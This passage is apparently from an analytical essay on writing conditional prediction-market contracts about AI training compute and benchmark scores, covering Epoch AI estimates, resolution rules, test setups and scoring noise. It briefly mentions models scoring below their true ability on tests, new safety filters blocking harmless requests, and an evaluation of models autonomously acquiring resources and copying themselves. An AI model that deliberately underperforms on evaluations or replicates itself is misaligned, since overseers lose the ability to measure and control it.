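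In a conditional market, that method can also bias the price, which is worse than being imprecise. If a high score on benchmark B persuades the referee that a model is large, the bets stand when the score is high and the exchange cancels them when it is low. The price would then be too high as a forecast for models that really are that large. Epoch AI itself warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how scores depend on compute, and a market on that relationship should leave them out too.

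### The largest known run

Epoch AI's overview of its data still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure RAND quoted in 2025. The overview gives no margin of error, but even a Confident rating would mean a range from about 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate for the previous model, Grok-3, was almost as high, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI considered that estimate fairly precise because it was based on the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk.

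At least one model has probably been trained with more compute than Grok 4 since then. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, cites New York Times figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). *My picture of the present in AI* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos and a model called Spud, assuming 200,000 H100s running 8-bit operations for three months at 40% utilisation. These are all round numbers, but each suggests more compute than Grok 4. The overview also seems a little out of date on data centres. Its largest has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November 2026, credits that site with about 1,475,000.

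According to the same overview, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4 in September 2025, the largest run would have reached about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026 and would reach 10^28 in July 2027. If the rough figures are right, the largest runs use about a third of the compute the trend predicts. Nesov expects about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the large model whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. The invented 40% chance in the example calculations now looks high.

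Developers may partly be choosing the slowdown. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, and McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. A market conditioned on 10^28 FLOP could therefore end in refunds even in a year of very fast progress, because no developer needed a run that large.

### What counts as training

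Epoch AI's training compute totals include pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the training of any earlier model that the new one builds on. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately, and relies mainly on the developer's description to distinguish it from pretraining. Two developers could therefore train models in the same way but have different totals because they described the training differently.

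Whether a rule counted the later stages of training didn't matter much when those stages used little compute. Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* asked whether any leading model would use more compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining before 2026, and counted all reinforcement learning as fine-tuning. Traders once gave this a 42% chance. After a Grok release, one trader who had doubted it conceded that reinforcement learning had grown much faster than expected. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, a rule that leaves it out counts only half the total. It should count, since it is now one of the main ways developers use compute to raise scores.

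Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is a harder case. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If a model of the same size writes all the training text, generating it adds a third to the training compute. It adds more if the writing model is larger or the developer discards most of the output. There is a good argument for counting this compute, because it replaces compute the developer would otherwise have used for training. But the developer may have bought the text or used it for five different models, and outsiders can't work out how much of the compute to assign to each model, so it is safer to leave it out of a contract that has to settle.

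Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's answers, raises a similar problem. A rule that also counted the large model's training compute could let a model small enough for a phone meet the condition. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's report that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Under that rule, the referee would have to add Claude's training compute, which is secret, to MiniMax's.

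Discarded runs and experiments make an even larger difference. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% paid for the final training of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. These are shares of spending, and research probably gets fewer operations per dollar, so the ratio in FLOP will be less extreme. Still, a compute threshold would be much easier to reach if the contract counted discarded runs and experiments. Counting them could also reverse the ranking of models by compute. For example, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

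Nesov also thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic keep training models they have already released, so a series of versions could together exceed a compute threshold that no single training run reaches. The sensible rule is to add up all the compute used to produce a model's weights (its stored parameters), counting each stage of training once.

### One model or any model, a minimum or a band

Any developer can satisfy the condition "if a model trained with at least 10^28 FLOP is released", and the highest score may belong to a smaller model from another developer. This condition suits a regulator who wants to know what AI will be able to do once training runs of this size are happening. A laboratory deciding whether to pay for its own run would prefer a condition that names that run. However, a single company can then cancel the market by changing its plans, and its staff know far more than anyone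 they trade with.

A minimum is easier to settle than a band because it has only one edge. The curve in the last section had a band from 10^28 to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. If Epoch AI's estimate falls exactly in the middle of that band, the chance that the true figure lies inside it is only 59% with a Confident rating and 30% with a Likely rating. Bands this narrow make sense only if developers publish their compute figures. Otherwise, Hanson's sawtooth contracts are the better choice.

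A minimum compute threshold goes out of date as more models exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as its low and high scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. A market with a minimum of 10^26 FLOP would now be effectively unconditional. The threshold should be high enough to describe a new scale of training, but not so high that the bets will almost certainly be cancelled.

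### Trained, announced or released

The date training ends is usually secret, and developers can keep improving a model for months afterwards. An announcement has a clear date, but a company can announce a size without letting anyone test the model. Release is the easiest of the three to check and makes independent evaluation possible. RAND asks whether someone will "train" a model, but the question's rules use the publication date in Epoch AI's database.

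This choice excludes models kept inside a company, however large they are, so the market wouldn't help a regulator worried about what laboratories do with unreleased systems. The word "release" also needs a definition, since a developer may begin with a preview for a few chosen customers.

A contract needs one deadline for the model's release and a later one for the evidence, because Epoch AI may publish its compute estimate months after a launch. If both deadlines fell on 31 December 2027, a model released that autumn could fail the condition only because its estimate wasn't ready. RAND's administrators will wait for the estimate, then date the answer back to the day of publication and ignore any forecasts made after it. That works on a site where people submit probabilities, but on an exchange, traders would already have paid each other for trades made after that date. Longer waits also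 discourage people from trading.

### Who decides

RAND Forecasting Initiative staff will resolve the question on 10^27 FLOP using a developer's direct statement or, if there is none, Epoch AI's estimate. If there is no statement and Epoch AI has stopped providing estimates, the staff will consult experts or other research organisations. The staff will void the question if a model published before the opening date turns out to have used that much compute.

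These rules are good but have a few gaps. They call for experts only if Epoch AI stops estimating altogether, so the question could stay unresolved indefinitely for a model like o3, which Epoch AI tracks without giving a number. They also ignore Epoch AI's confidence ratings, so an estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP rated "Speculative" would settle the question as firmly as a published figure. Even an honest statement from a developer can be too general to use. McCandlish spoke of "most" of the year's Claude models, so a referee can't tell whether his statement applies to a particular one. The newspaper figure for GPT-6 Astra, which is just under RAND's threshold, doesn't come from a source on the list.

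Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) relied on a single authority, asking whether the government would deem, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The 32 forecasters put the chance at 90%, and Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Metaculus did not give a reason for the annulment, but the revocation is probably the explanation, since the threshold and the date both match.

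The next month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The forecasters had apparently been right about the compute, and they would probably have been paid if their question had been settled using Epoch AI's estimates. The question failed because it depended on a government procedure that a new president could abolish immediately.

### What the law makes developers disclose

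Current laws set thresholds for training compute, but they are less help in resolving a compute condition than one might expect. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also document the computing resources used and give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not their FLOP counts. The Act's preamble also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, so a developer's EU figure might not match Epoch AI's even if it became public.

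California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework, but none of them has to disclose the amount of compute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says the state is still deciding how to implement the law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold, and late amendments brought it close to the Californian law.

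A legal filing can therefore show that a model was trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but it can't settle the example question, whose threshold is a thousand or a hundred times higher. The political debate is about lowering the legal threshold further, which wouldn't help distinguish 9 × 10^27 from 10^28 FLOP. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, arguing that 10^26 misses some capable models, and says the change might cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. Sacks objects that a cutoff so far below the leading models would burden smaller developers.

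Independent inspectors might be able to verify how much compute a model was trained with. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and says it plans to embed outside evaluators with access to internal systems and data. Such an evaluator could confirm whether a model's training compute was above or below a threshold without publishing the number, which would remove much of the commercial objection to disclosure. So far this is one company's plan, and the arrangement would have to cover every developer that might plausibly reach the threshold.

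### Other conditions

Because compute is so hard to verify, a question writer might use spending instead, since publicly traded companies have to publish accounts. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that includes serving customers and research as well as training. Even the cost of a single training run is a poor guide to how much compute it used. Denain and Wu calculate the cost by dividing the run's FLOP count by the FLOP a chip achieves in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price of a chip. With their ranges of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and 15–35% utilisation, a 16-bit run of 10^28 FLOP would cost between $12 billion and $56 billion.

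Chip capacity has the advantage that data centres are visible, and Epoch AI follows their construction through satellite images and permits. If one developer had the whole of Colossus 2 for three months, at 40% utilisation and with 8-bit operations, it could perform about 9 × 10^27 operations, just short of the threshold. But Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection and SpaceXAI, which owns the chips, all use the site. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that the capacity a developer uses differs from the capacity it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it presents estimates of actual use for five leading developers, which could support a condition such as "if any developer uses the equivalent of five million H100s by the end of 2027". A government could learn something from the price in such a market about the effect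 of export controls or power shortages, but less about what one very large model can do.

A release date or a product name is the easiest condition to check, so a condition such as "if OpenAI releases GPT-7 by December 2027" will rarely cause a dispute. But you can infer almost nothing about a model's scale from its name, as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 showed.

Effective compute is meant to account for better algorithms, which McCandlish noted raw compute leaves out. In the survey on faster AI progress, METR defined the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's compute to match the newer one, using the algorithms of that earlier time and about three months of adaptation. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed only half as much compute for the same result, effective compute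 grew fourfold.

Nobody can observe that quantity, because nobody trains the very large model with older methods that the definition calls for. METR's question relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the economic value of the two models. The quantity also depends on the scale at which one measures it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which one technique saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

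A more basic objection for market designers is that effective compute and the benchmark score are both defined by what the model can do. The price in a market on the score given a certain effective compute would therefore come close to a forecast of a model's capability on the condition that it has that capability. This might help someone who wants to know how one test relates to general ability, but a laboratory couldn't use it to predict what its spending will buy.

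Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Loss also depends on which text the developer tests the model on. A market within one company could keep that text the same, but a public market would need all developers to report loss on the same text.

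Raw compute is still the best choice for the example question. Developers decide it in advance, regulators already write it into law, and the difficulties of checking it are at least well known. The wording below counts only compute that outsiders might be able to estimate, and it has a panel make the final decision so that the question can't go unresolved.

> The condition is met if, after this market opens and by 31 December 2027, any developer releases an AI model whose training took at least 10^28 operations. Training means pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including generating the model's answers during reinforcement learning. If the developer started from an earlier model's weights, training those weights counts too. Generating synthetic data, training a teacher model, experiments and abandoned runs do not count. Operations count equally whatever their number format,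 and a combined multiplication and addition counts as two. A model is released once members of the public or businesses in at least one country can use it, free or for payment, without individual approval. The exchange will rely on the first of these that is available: a finding by an independent evaluator with access to the training records; a public statement in which the developer names the model and says whether it reached the threshold; and Epoch AI's central estimate, if Epoch AI rates it Confident or Likely and did not derive it from benchmark scores. If none is available by 31 May 2028, three people named before trading opens will decide by majority, without considering benchmark scores, whether any released model more likely than not reached the threshold. The exchange will announce the decision by 30 June 2028, and later revisions will not change it.

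## Defining the outcome: which evaluation result counts

Once the exchange has established that a large enough model exists, it must still choose which score to pay on, because one model can have several scores on the same test. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that it also scored 70.3%.

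ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must play without being told the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same games. The two results differ because of the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and limits around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes both setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long, using features the developer built for its own products.

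| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A scalar contract on "GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" could therefore defensibly settle at two different values. Someone who bought it at 85 cents would gain 15 cents at one value and lose 14.7 cents at the other. Even a bet on which company ranks first can depend on the setup. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%, well ahead of the OpenAI model that scored 100% with an adapter.

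A contract written in May 2026 that named the ARC Prize leaderboard as its source would have been clear when it opened and ambiguous by September, and even a careful question writer could have missed the problem. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from that spring, gives each model one score, both below half a percent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one approach for all developers so that comparisons are fair. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran both setups and said it would report both from then on.

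A shared, minimal setup makes models easier to compare and keeps improvements in the surrounding software from being mistaken for improvements in the model. OpenAI argues that customers use the model with features that this setup leaves out, so the test doesn't measure the product they buy. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do should probably prefer OpenAI's approach. The fixed setup is better for a laboratory trying to learn what extra compute adds, provided it doesn't hold back larger models more than smaller ones.

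### Attempts and running budget

Even within one setup, the score depends on the model's reasoning effort setting. On the standard setup, ARC Prize measured 17.5% for GPT-6 Astra at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, at $26,098 against $48,090 for medium, presumably because a model that figures out a game finishes it in fewer moves. A limit of $30,000 per run would have excluded every setting except the maximum. With the adapter, every setting cost less than $24,000 and scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning turned off.

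Epoch AI limits tokens instead of money on FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model may use up to a million tokens on each problem and must submit an answer once it passes 660,000. It can run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. Token limits are easy to enforce, but a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model, so models with the same token limit can have different budgets. A dollar limit treats models more evenly. It also buys more tokens as prices fall, which is fine if traders know that when they bet.

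The number of attempts can matter more than either limit. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, it scores about 20% with one attempt. If the evaluator allows five attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them is right, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This method, known as pass@k, needs a grader who already has the answers, so it exaggerates what a user without them would get. A model that must submit only one of its five answers has to choose it without the grader's help.

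The rules of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* excluded pass@k but allowed other ways of improving a model's results, as long as the computing cost no more than paying a person to do the same work equally well. This cost limit is sensible but hard to apply, because somebody has to estimate what a mathematician would charge for a problem that might take several days, and developers rarely disclose what their best runs cost.

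### Who runs the test

Traders in that Manifold market also had one of the few public arguments over how to settle an AI contract. OpenAI, using its own test setup, had announced that its o3-mini model scored 32% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's figure was less than half as high. An earlier market in the series had paid out on "above 30%" because of OpenAI's announcement. One trader objected that a company has every incentive to inflate its results, and compared the score to an SAT result from a candidate with unlimited time, internet access and ten attempts. Another replied that using more computing power isn't cheating if the model never sees the answers, and that the market was about AI systems, including the software around the model.

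The rules relied on AI Digest, which ran the forecasting survey that the question came from, rather than on either company as the final authority. The traders couldn't tell whether AI Digest would accept the 32%. One of them said that if it didn't, Manifold would probably have to reverse the earlier payout. Reversing a payout is a nuisance on a play-money site, but on a real-money exchange the winners might already have withdrawn their money.

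Outside testers can get a different result from the developer even when nobody has cheated. OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured about 10% the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that the set of problems had changed in the meantime. A market on what a publicly available model can do should count only tests of the released version, run by someone other than the developer.

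An independent tester may still have ties to a developer. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. A trader betting on OpenAI against its rivals would want to know this, even though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

### Chance

Suppose benchmark B has 500 tasks, and a model can solve 80% of all the tasks of that kind that anyone might write. Its score will depend partly on which 500 the organiser happened to choose. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

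> √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The score will be within 1.8 points of 80 about two times in three, and within 3.5 points about 19 times in 20. A yes-or-no contract on a score of at least 80 is therefore close to a coin toss for this model. A weaker model with a true rate of 78% would still reach the cut-off about 15% of the time, and a stronger one at 82% would miss it about 11% of the time.

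Scores on smaller benchmarks are much noisier. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, has 43 problems, so each is worth more than two percentage points. If a model's true solve rate is 80%, the standard error of its score is 6.1 points.

Traders face less uncertainty than this if the organiser fixes the tasks before trading starts, because they are betting on those 500 tasks rather than on tasks in general. The score still varies between runs. Suppose the model always solves 350 of the tasks, never solves 50, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its average score is 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 tasks, or 1 percentage point. Averaging four runs would reduce that to half a point. But if someone runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result, luck adds about 1.5 points on average.

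A scalar contract limits the effect of scoring errors. If it pays one cent per point, a score that is 1.8 points too high changes the payout by 1.8 cents. In a yes-or-no contract, the same error can send a whole dollar to the wrong trader if it pushes the score across the cut-off. An exchange that prefers yes-or-no contracts should list them at enough different cut-offs that little money depends on any one.

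### Flawed questions

Errors in a benchmark can affect results far more than chance does. The share of faulty problems in FrontierMath had been estimated at 7% to 10%, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, changed 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed another five.

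Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the original version an error rate of 43% for those tiers and 40% for Tier 4. If a model gets no credit on a faulty problem, the highest score it can earn on Tiers 1 to 3 is 57%. To put old scores on a scale that ends at 100, Epoch AI divides by that maximum:

> 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.43) = 0.70

A model with a raw score of 40% had thus solved about 70% of the solvable problems. A trader using the older estimates of the error rate would have corrected the score to only 43% or 44%. A contract paying one cent per point would pay about 30 cents more on the rescaled score than on the raw one, which is similar to the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups.

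The correction isn't exact, because a model can sometimes match a wrong reference answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the reverse case. The statement of a sample problem contained a misprint, and several models gave the right answer to the problem as printed, but not the answer its author intended.

Late in 2025, traders on Manifold were arguing about whether a single model could reach 70% on FrontierMath. They discussed an Epoch AI article on how much of the benchmark was within reach, and one trader noted that all the models' runs combined had solved 57% of the problems. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the models had between them solved nearly every valid problem, and it hinted at the benchmark's ceiling before anyone announced it.

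Polymarket's contract on a score of at least 90% had the same hidden problem. That score was practically out of reach on the original problems, so buyers were in effect betting that Epoch AI would repair the test. Scores rose quickly after the repair. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, reports 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which means the model missed about one problem.

The June correction raised scores across the board but left the order of the models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI first published corrected scores for only some models and added Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Pro models later. An exchange that looked up "the highest score" in the meantime could have missed the best model.

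### Ceilings, leaks and tuning

A benchmark stops being useful for forecasting when every strong model gets nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. GPT-6 Astra, using an adapter, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, about six months after the benchmark's launch in March. The example market would run for more than a year, so benchmark B has to be hard enough that the best current models score perhaps 10% or 20%. On an easier test, the price would soon be near 100 cents whether or not anyone trained a larger model. A test on which every model scores zero would also be a poor choice, because traders would have no trend to start from.

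Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into a model's training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation tries to limit this by reporting top scores only on unpublished tasks. Hidden tasks can still leak, since testing a commercial model normally means sending them to its developer's servers. LiveBench, the coding benchmark behind one of Kalshi's contracts, rewrites its questions from time to time so that models can't memorise the answers, as 商傳媒 notes. This means traders don't know exactly which test they are betting on.

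Developers can also train a model on thousands of similar tasks without seeing the test tasks. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from ordinary training, so a rule against it would be difficult to enforce. Faisal cites a specialised model with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test. The largest Llama 3.1 model has more than 5,000 times as many parameters. If special training lets such a small model do so well, the benchmark's highest score may have little to do with training compute, which would make it a poor outcome for a market conditioned on compute. A contract can at least exclude systems built for one benchmark.

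A model may also score below its true ability on a test, and the contract pays on that score.

### When the source changes

Many contracts just name a web page and a time. Kalshi takes one reading of LiveBench's coding average on 31 December 2026 and ignores later revisions, much as it does with Arena's ratings, according to 商傳媒. This lets the exchange pay promptly, but the outcome depends on a single reading. In August Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, about two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had withdrawn the model in June because of US export controls and brought it back in July with new safety filters, which also blocked some harmless requests. Some experts thought the 85.99 already reflected the filters. If they were wrong, retesting the model with the filters could have produced a different leader, even though the model's name had not changed.

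The list of eligible companies also matters. Abacus.AI was in fifth place in August with 82.47, but Kalshi had no contract for it. The expert panel that 商傳媒 describes gave a 9.5% chance that an unlisted company would win, leaving all nine contracts worthless. If the panel was right, the fair prices of the nine contracts add up to 90.5 cents, and anyone who rescales them to sum to 100% will overrate every company on the list. A tenth contract for "any other company" would fix this.

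Kalshi's Arena contracts are more exact about which ratings count. The terms on Solflare's *AI capability growth before July?* specify the ratings with style control removed. Without that detail, the choice of list could decide a contract, since the two figures published for the leader in November differed by 12 points. But the terms call the site by two of its former names, "LMSYS" and "LM Arena", and depend on Arena continuing to offer ratings without style control.

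A market that resolves on a single reading can pay out on a result that soon changes, as happened in two disputes outside AI. Astral Codex Ten describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. Kalshi paid out on the New York Times' first figure, and the newspaper published a higher one the next day. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the contract resolved, the map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket paid the buyers, the change disappeared, and the institute said it had never approved the change. Requiring the reported result to stand unchanged for two weeks would probably have prevented both mistakes.

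How much detail the rules need depends partly on how the exchange decides outcomes. At Kalshi, a staff member judges whether the event meets the criteria. Polymarket leaves the decision to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote and lose some of their money if they are in the minority. This rewards them for guessing how others will vote, which usually means choosing the correct answer. But when a model has two defensible scores, it isn't obvious which one the other voters will choose.

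### Epoch AI's capability index

An index that combines many tests avoids the ceiling of any one of them, but its method can change while a market is open. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known example. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it places models and benchmarks on one scale, using a method from educational testing. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

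> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. One of the ARC-AGI benchmarks has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score about 25% on it, and a model at 150 about 72%. Going from 165 to 175 raises the expected score only from 98.4% to 99.8%. The index can still measure that improvement if it includes other tests that are hard enough.

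Epoch AI changed its capability index several times in 2026. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reported that by the spring the index had begun to use each model's best result across settings. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index built from 41 benchmarks, but the current version uses 59. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the index moved on 4 November to a Bayesian method, which calculates a range of plausible values for each model. The published number is now the average of that range, with a 90% interval around it. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

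Revising a capabilities index can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. In Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders bet on ranges five points wide. The person resolving the market normally uses the latest official score, but if the meaning of the scores changes, that person may adjust them to be comparable with the old ones or declare the result ambiguous. These rules are better than none, but traders have to guess whether a new statistical method counts as a change of meaning. It would be simpler to save a copy of the data and code on the day the market opens and calculate the final score with that version.

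The index could also leave out the strongest models, which are the ones traders would most want scored. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after Epoch AI has adjusted them for guessing and known errors. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would not qualify.

### Choosing the kind of outcome

A composite index suits a question about general progress over several years, because Epoch AI can add harder tests as old ones saturate. But a single number can hide large differences between skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four parts. On its estimates, models have passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead on what it calls fluid intelligence. However, four of ten runs of the calculation reached a different solution, which shifts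 the estimated dates at which models overtake people by a few months to years.

Another option is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests leading models. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It isn't capped at 100%, and an answer in hours is easier to understand than an index score. However, the estimate for a very strong model depends on the few longest tasks in the set, and long tasks with known human times are expensive to produce.

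A market on time horizons also needs a different payout. If a contract paid a fixed amount per hour and traders thought 20 hours and 500 hours were equally likely, its price would correspond to the average, 260 hours, and small changes in the chance of an enormous result would move the price a lot. A contract that pays a fixed amount for each doubling avoids this. In the example, its price would correspond to 100 hours, which is the same number of doublings from 20 as from 500.

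Expert judges can assess work that has no answer key. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its index. An insurer or an employer might learn more from that result than from the index. But judges disagree, their standards change over time, and a judge who knows which model produced the work may favour that model. Traders would be betting partly on how the judges will score, so a panel is easier to defend as a fallback than as the main way to resolve the market.

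For the example question, a single benchmark with hidden tasks is the best choice. Anyone with access to the tasks can repeat the test, and a fixed version keeps the meaning of the score stable while the market is open. The benchmark measures a narrower ability than a regulator would like, but a laboratory or regulator can more easily open several markets on different skills than settle one on a vague general measure.

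The wording below assumes that the organiser of benchmark B keeps 500 tasks private and fixes them before trading begins. It allows the memory features that developers sell to everyone, because customers will use them, but keeps the other conditions constant. With a limit of $50 per task, three complete runs cost at most $75,000 per model. If the organiser finds faulty tasks, only the sound ones count, so traders bet on the share of valid tasks that a model can solve and don't have to guess how many are faulty.

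> The outcome is the highest qualifying score on version 1.0 of benchmark B by any general-purpose AI model released by 31 December 2027, whatever its size. Systems built mainly for this benchmark do not count. The score is the percentage of the 500 private tasks that the model solves, averaged over three complete runs and not rounded. A test counts only if the benchmark's organiser, or an independent evaluator authorised by the organiser, runs it on a released version of the model. Before testing starts, the developer may choose one reasoning setting; otherwise the evaluator chooses. The model submits one answer per task. It may run Python but may not use the internet. It may use any feature for keeping or condensing its history that the developer offers to ordinary customers. Each task may cost at most $50 at list prices, and an unfinished task counts as unsolved. The exchange will read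 the organiser's results page at noon UTC on 30 April 2028 and use the highest qualifying score that has been posted there unchanged for 14 days. Later revisions will not change the outcome. If the organiser corrects or withdraws tasks before that date, the score covers only the unchanged tasks, as long as at least 250 remain. A score does not count if the organiser finds that the model's developer trained it on the private tasks. If the page is unavailable or its results are unclear, the three people named to decide the condition will determine the score by majority vote from the evaluators' records. They may not estimate it from other benchmarks or from a developer's own tests. If fewer than 250 unchanged tasks remain, or if no model that met the compute condition has a qualifying score, the exchange will cancel all bets and return the stakes.

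## Cancelled bets, missing results and thin trading

Bets on the example question are refunded if nobody releases a large enough model in time, or if such a model never gets a valid score. Traders have little reason to correct a wrong price when the condition looks unlikely to be met. Missing scores can make the price misleading even with thousands of careful traders, because the reason a score is missing may be related to what it would have been.

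### A forecast nobody could check

One of the Metaculus pairs shows how annulment affects a forecast. Its condition was that a language model would pass a test of autonomous replication and adaptation before 2025, meaning it could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Its outcome was whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities, taken from the question *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023).

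The 28 forecasters put the chance of a pause at 3% if a model passed the test and 1% if none did. No model passed, and none of the three companies paused. Metaculus therefore resolved the 1% forecast as "no" and annulled the 3% one, so there is no outcome against which to check the 3% estimate.

The forecasters also had little reason to work on the "if yes" forecast. In Metaculus' *Will an LLM pass an ARA evaluation before 2025?* (2023), 39 people ended up giving the condition a 1% chance. At those odds, such a forecast had about a 1% chance of affecting anyone's score.

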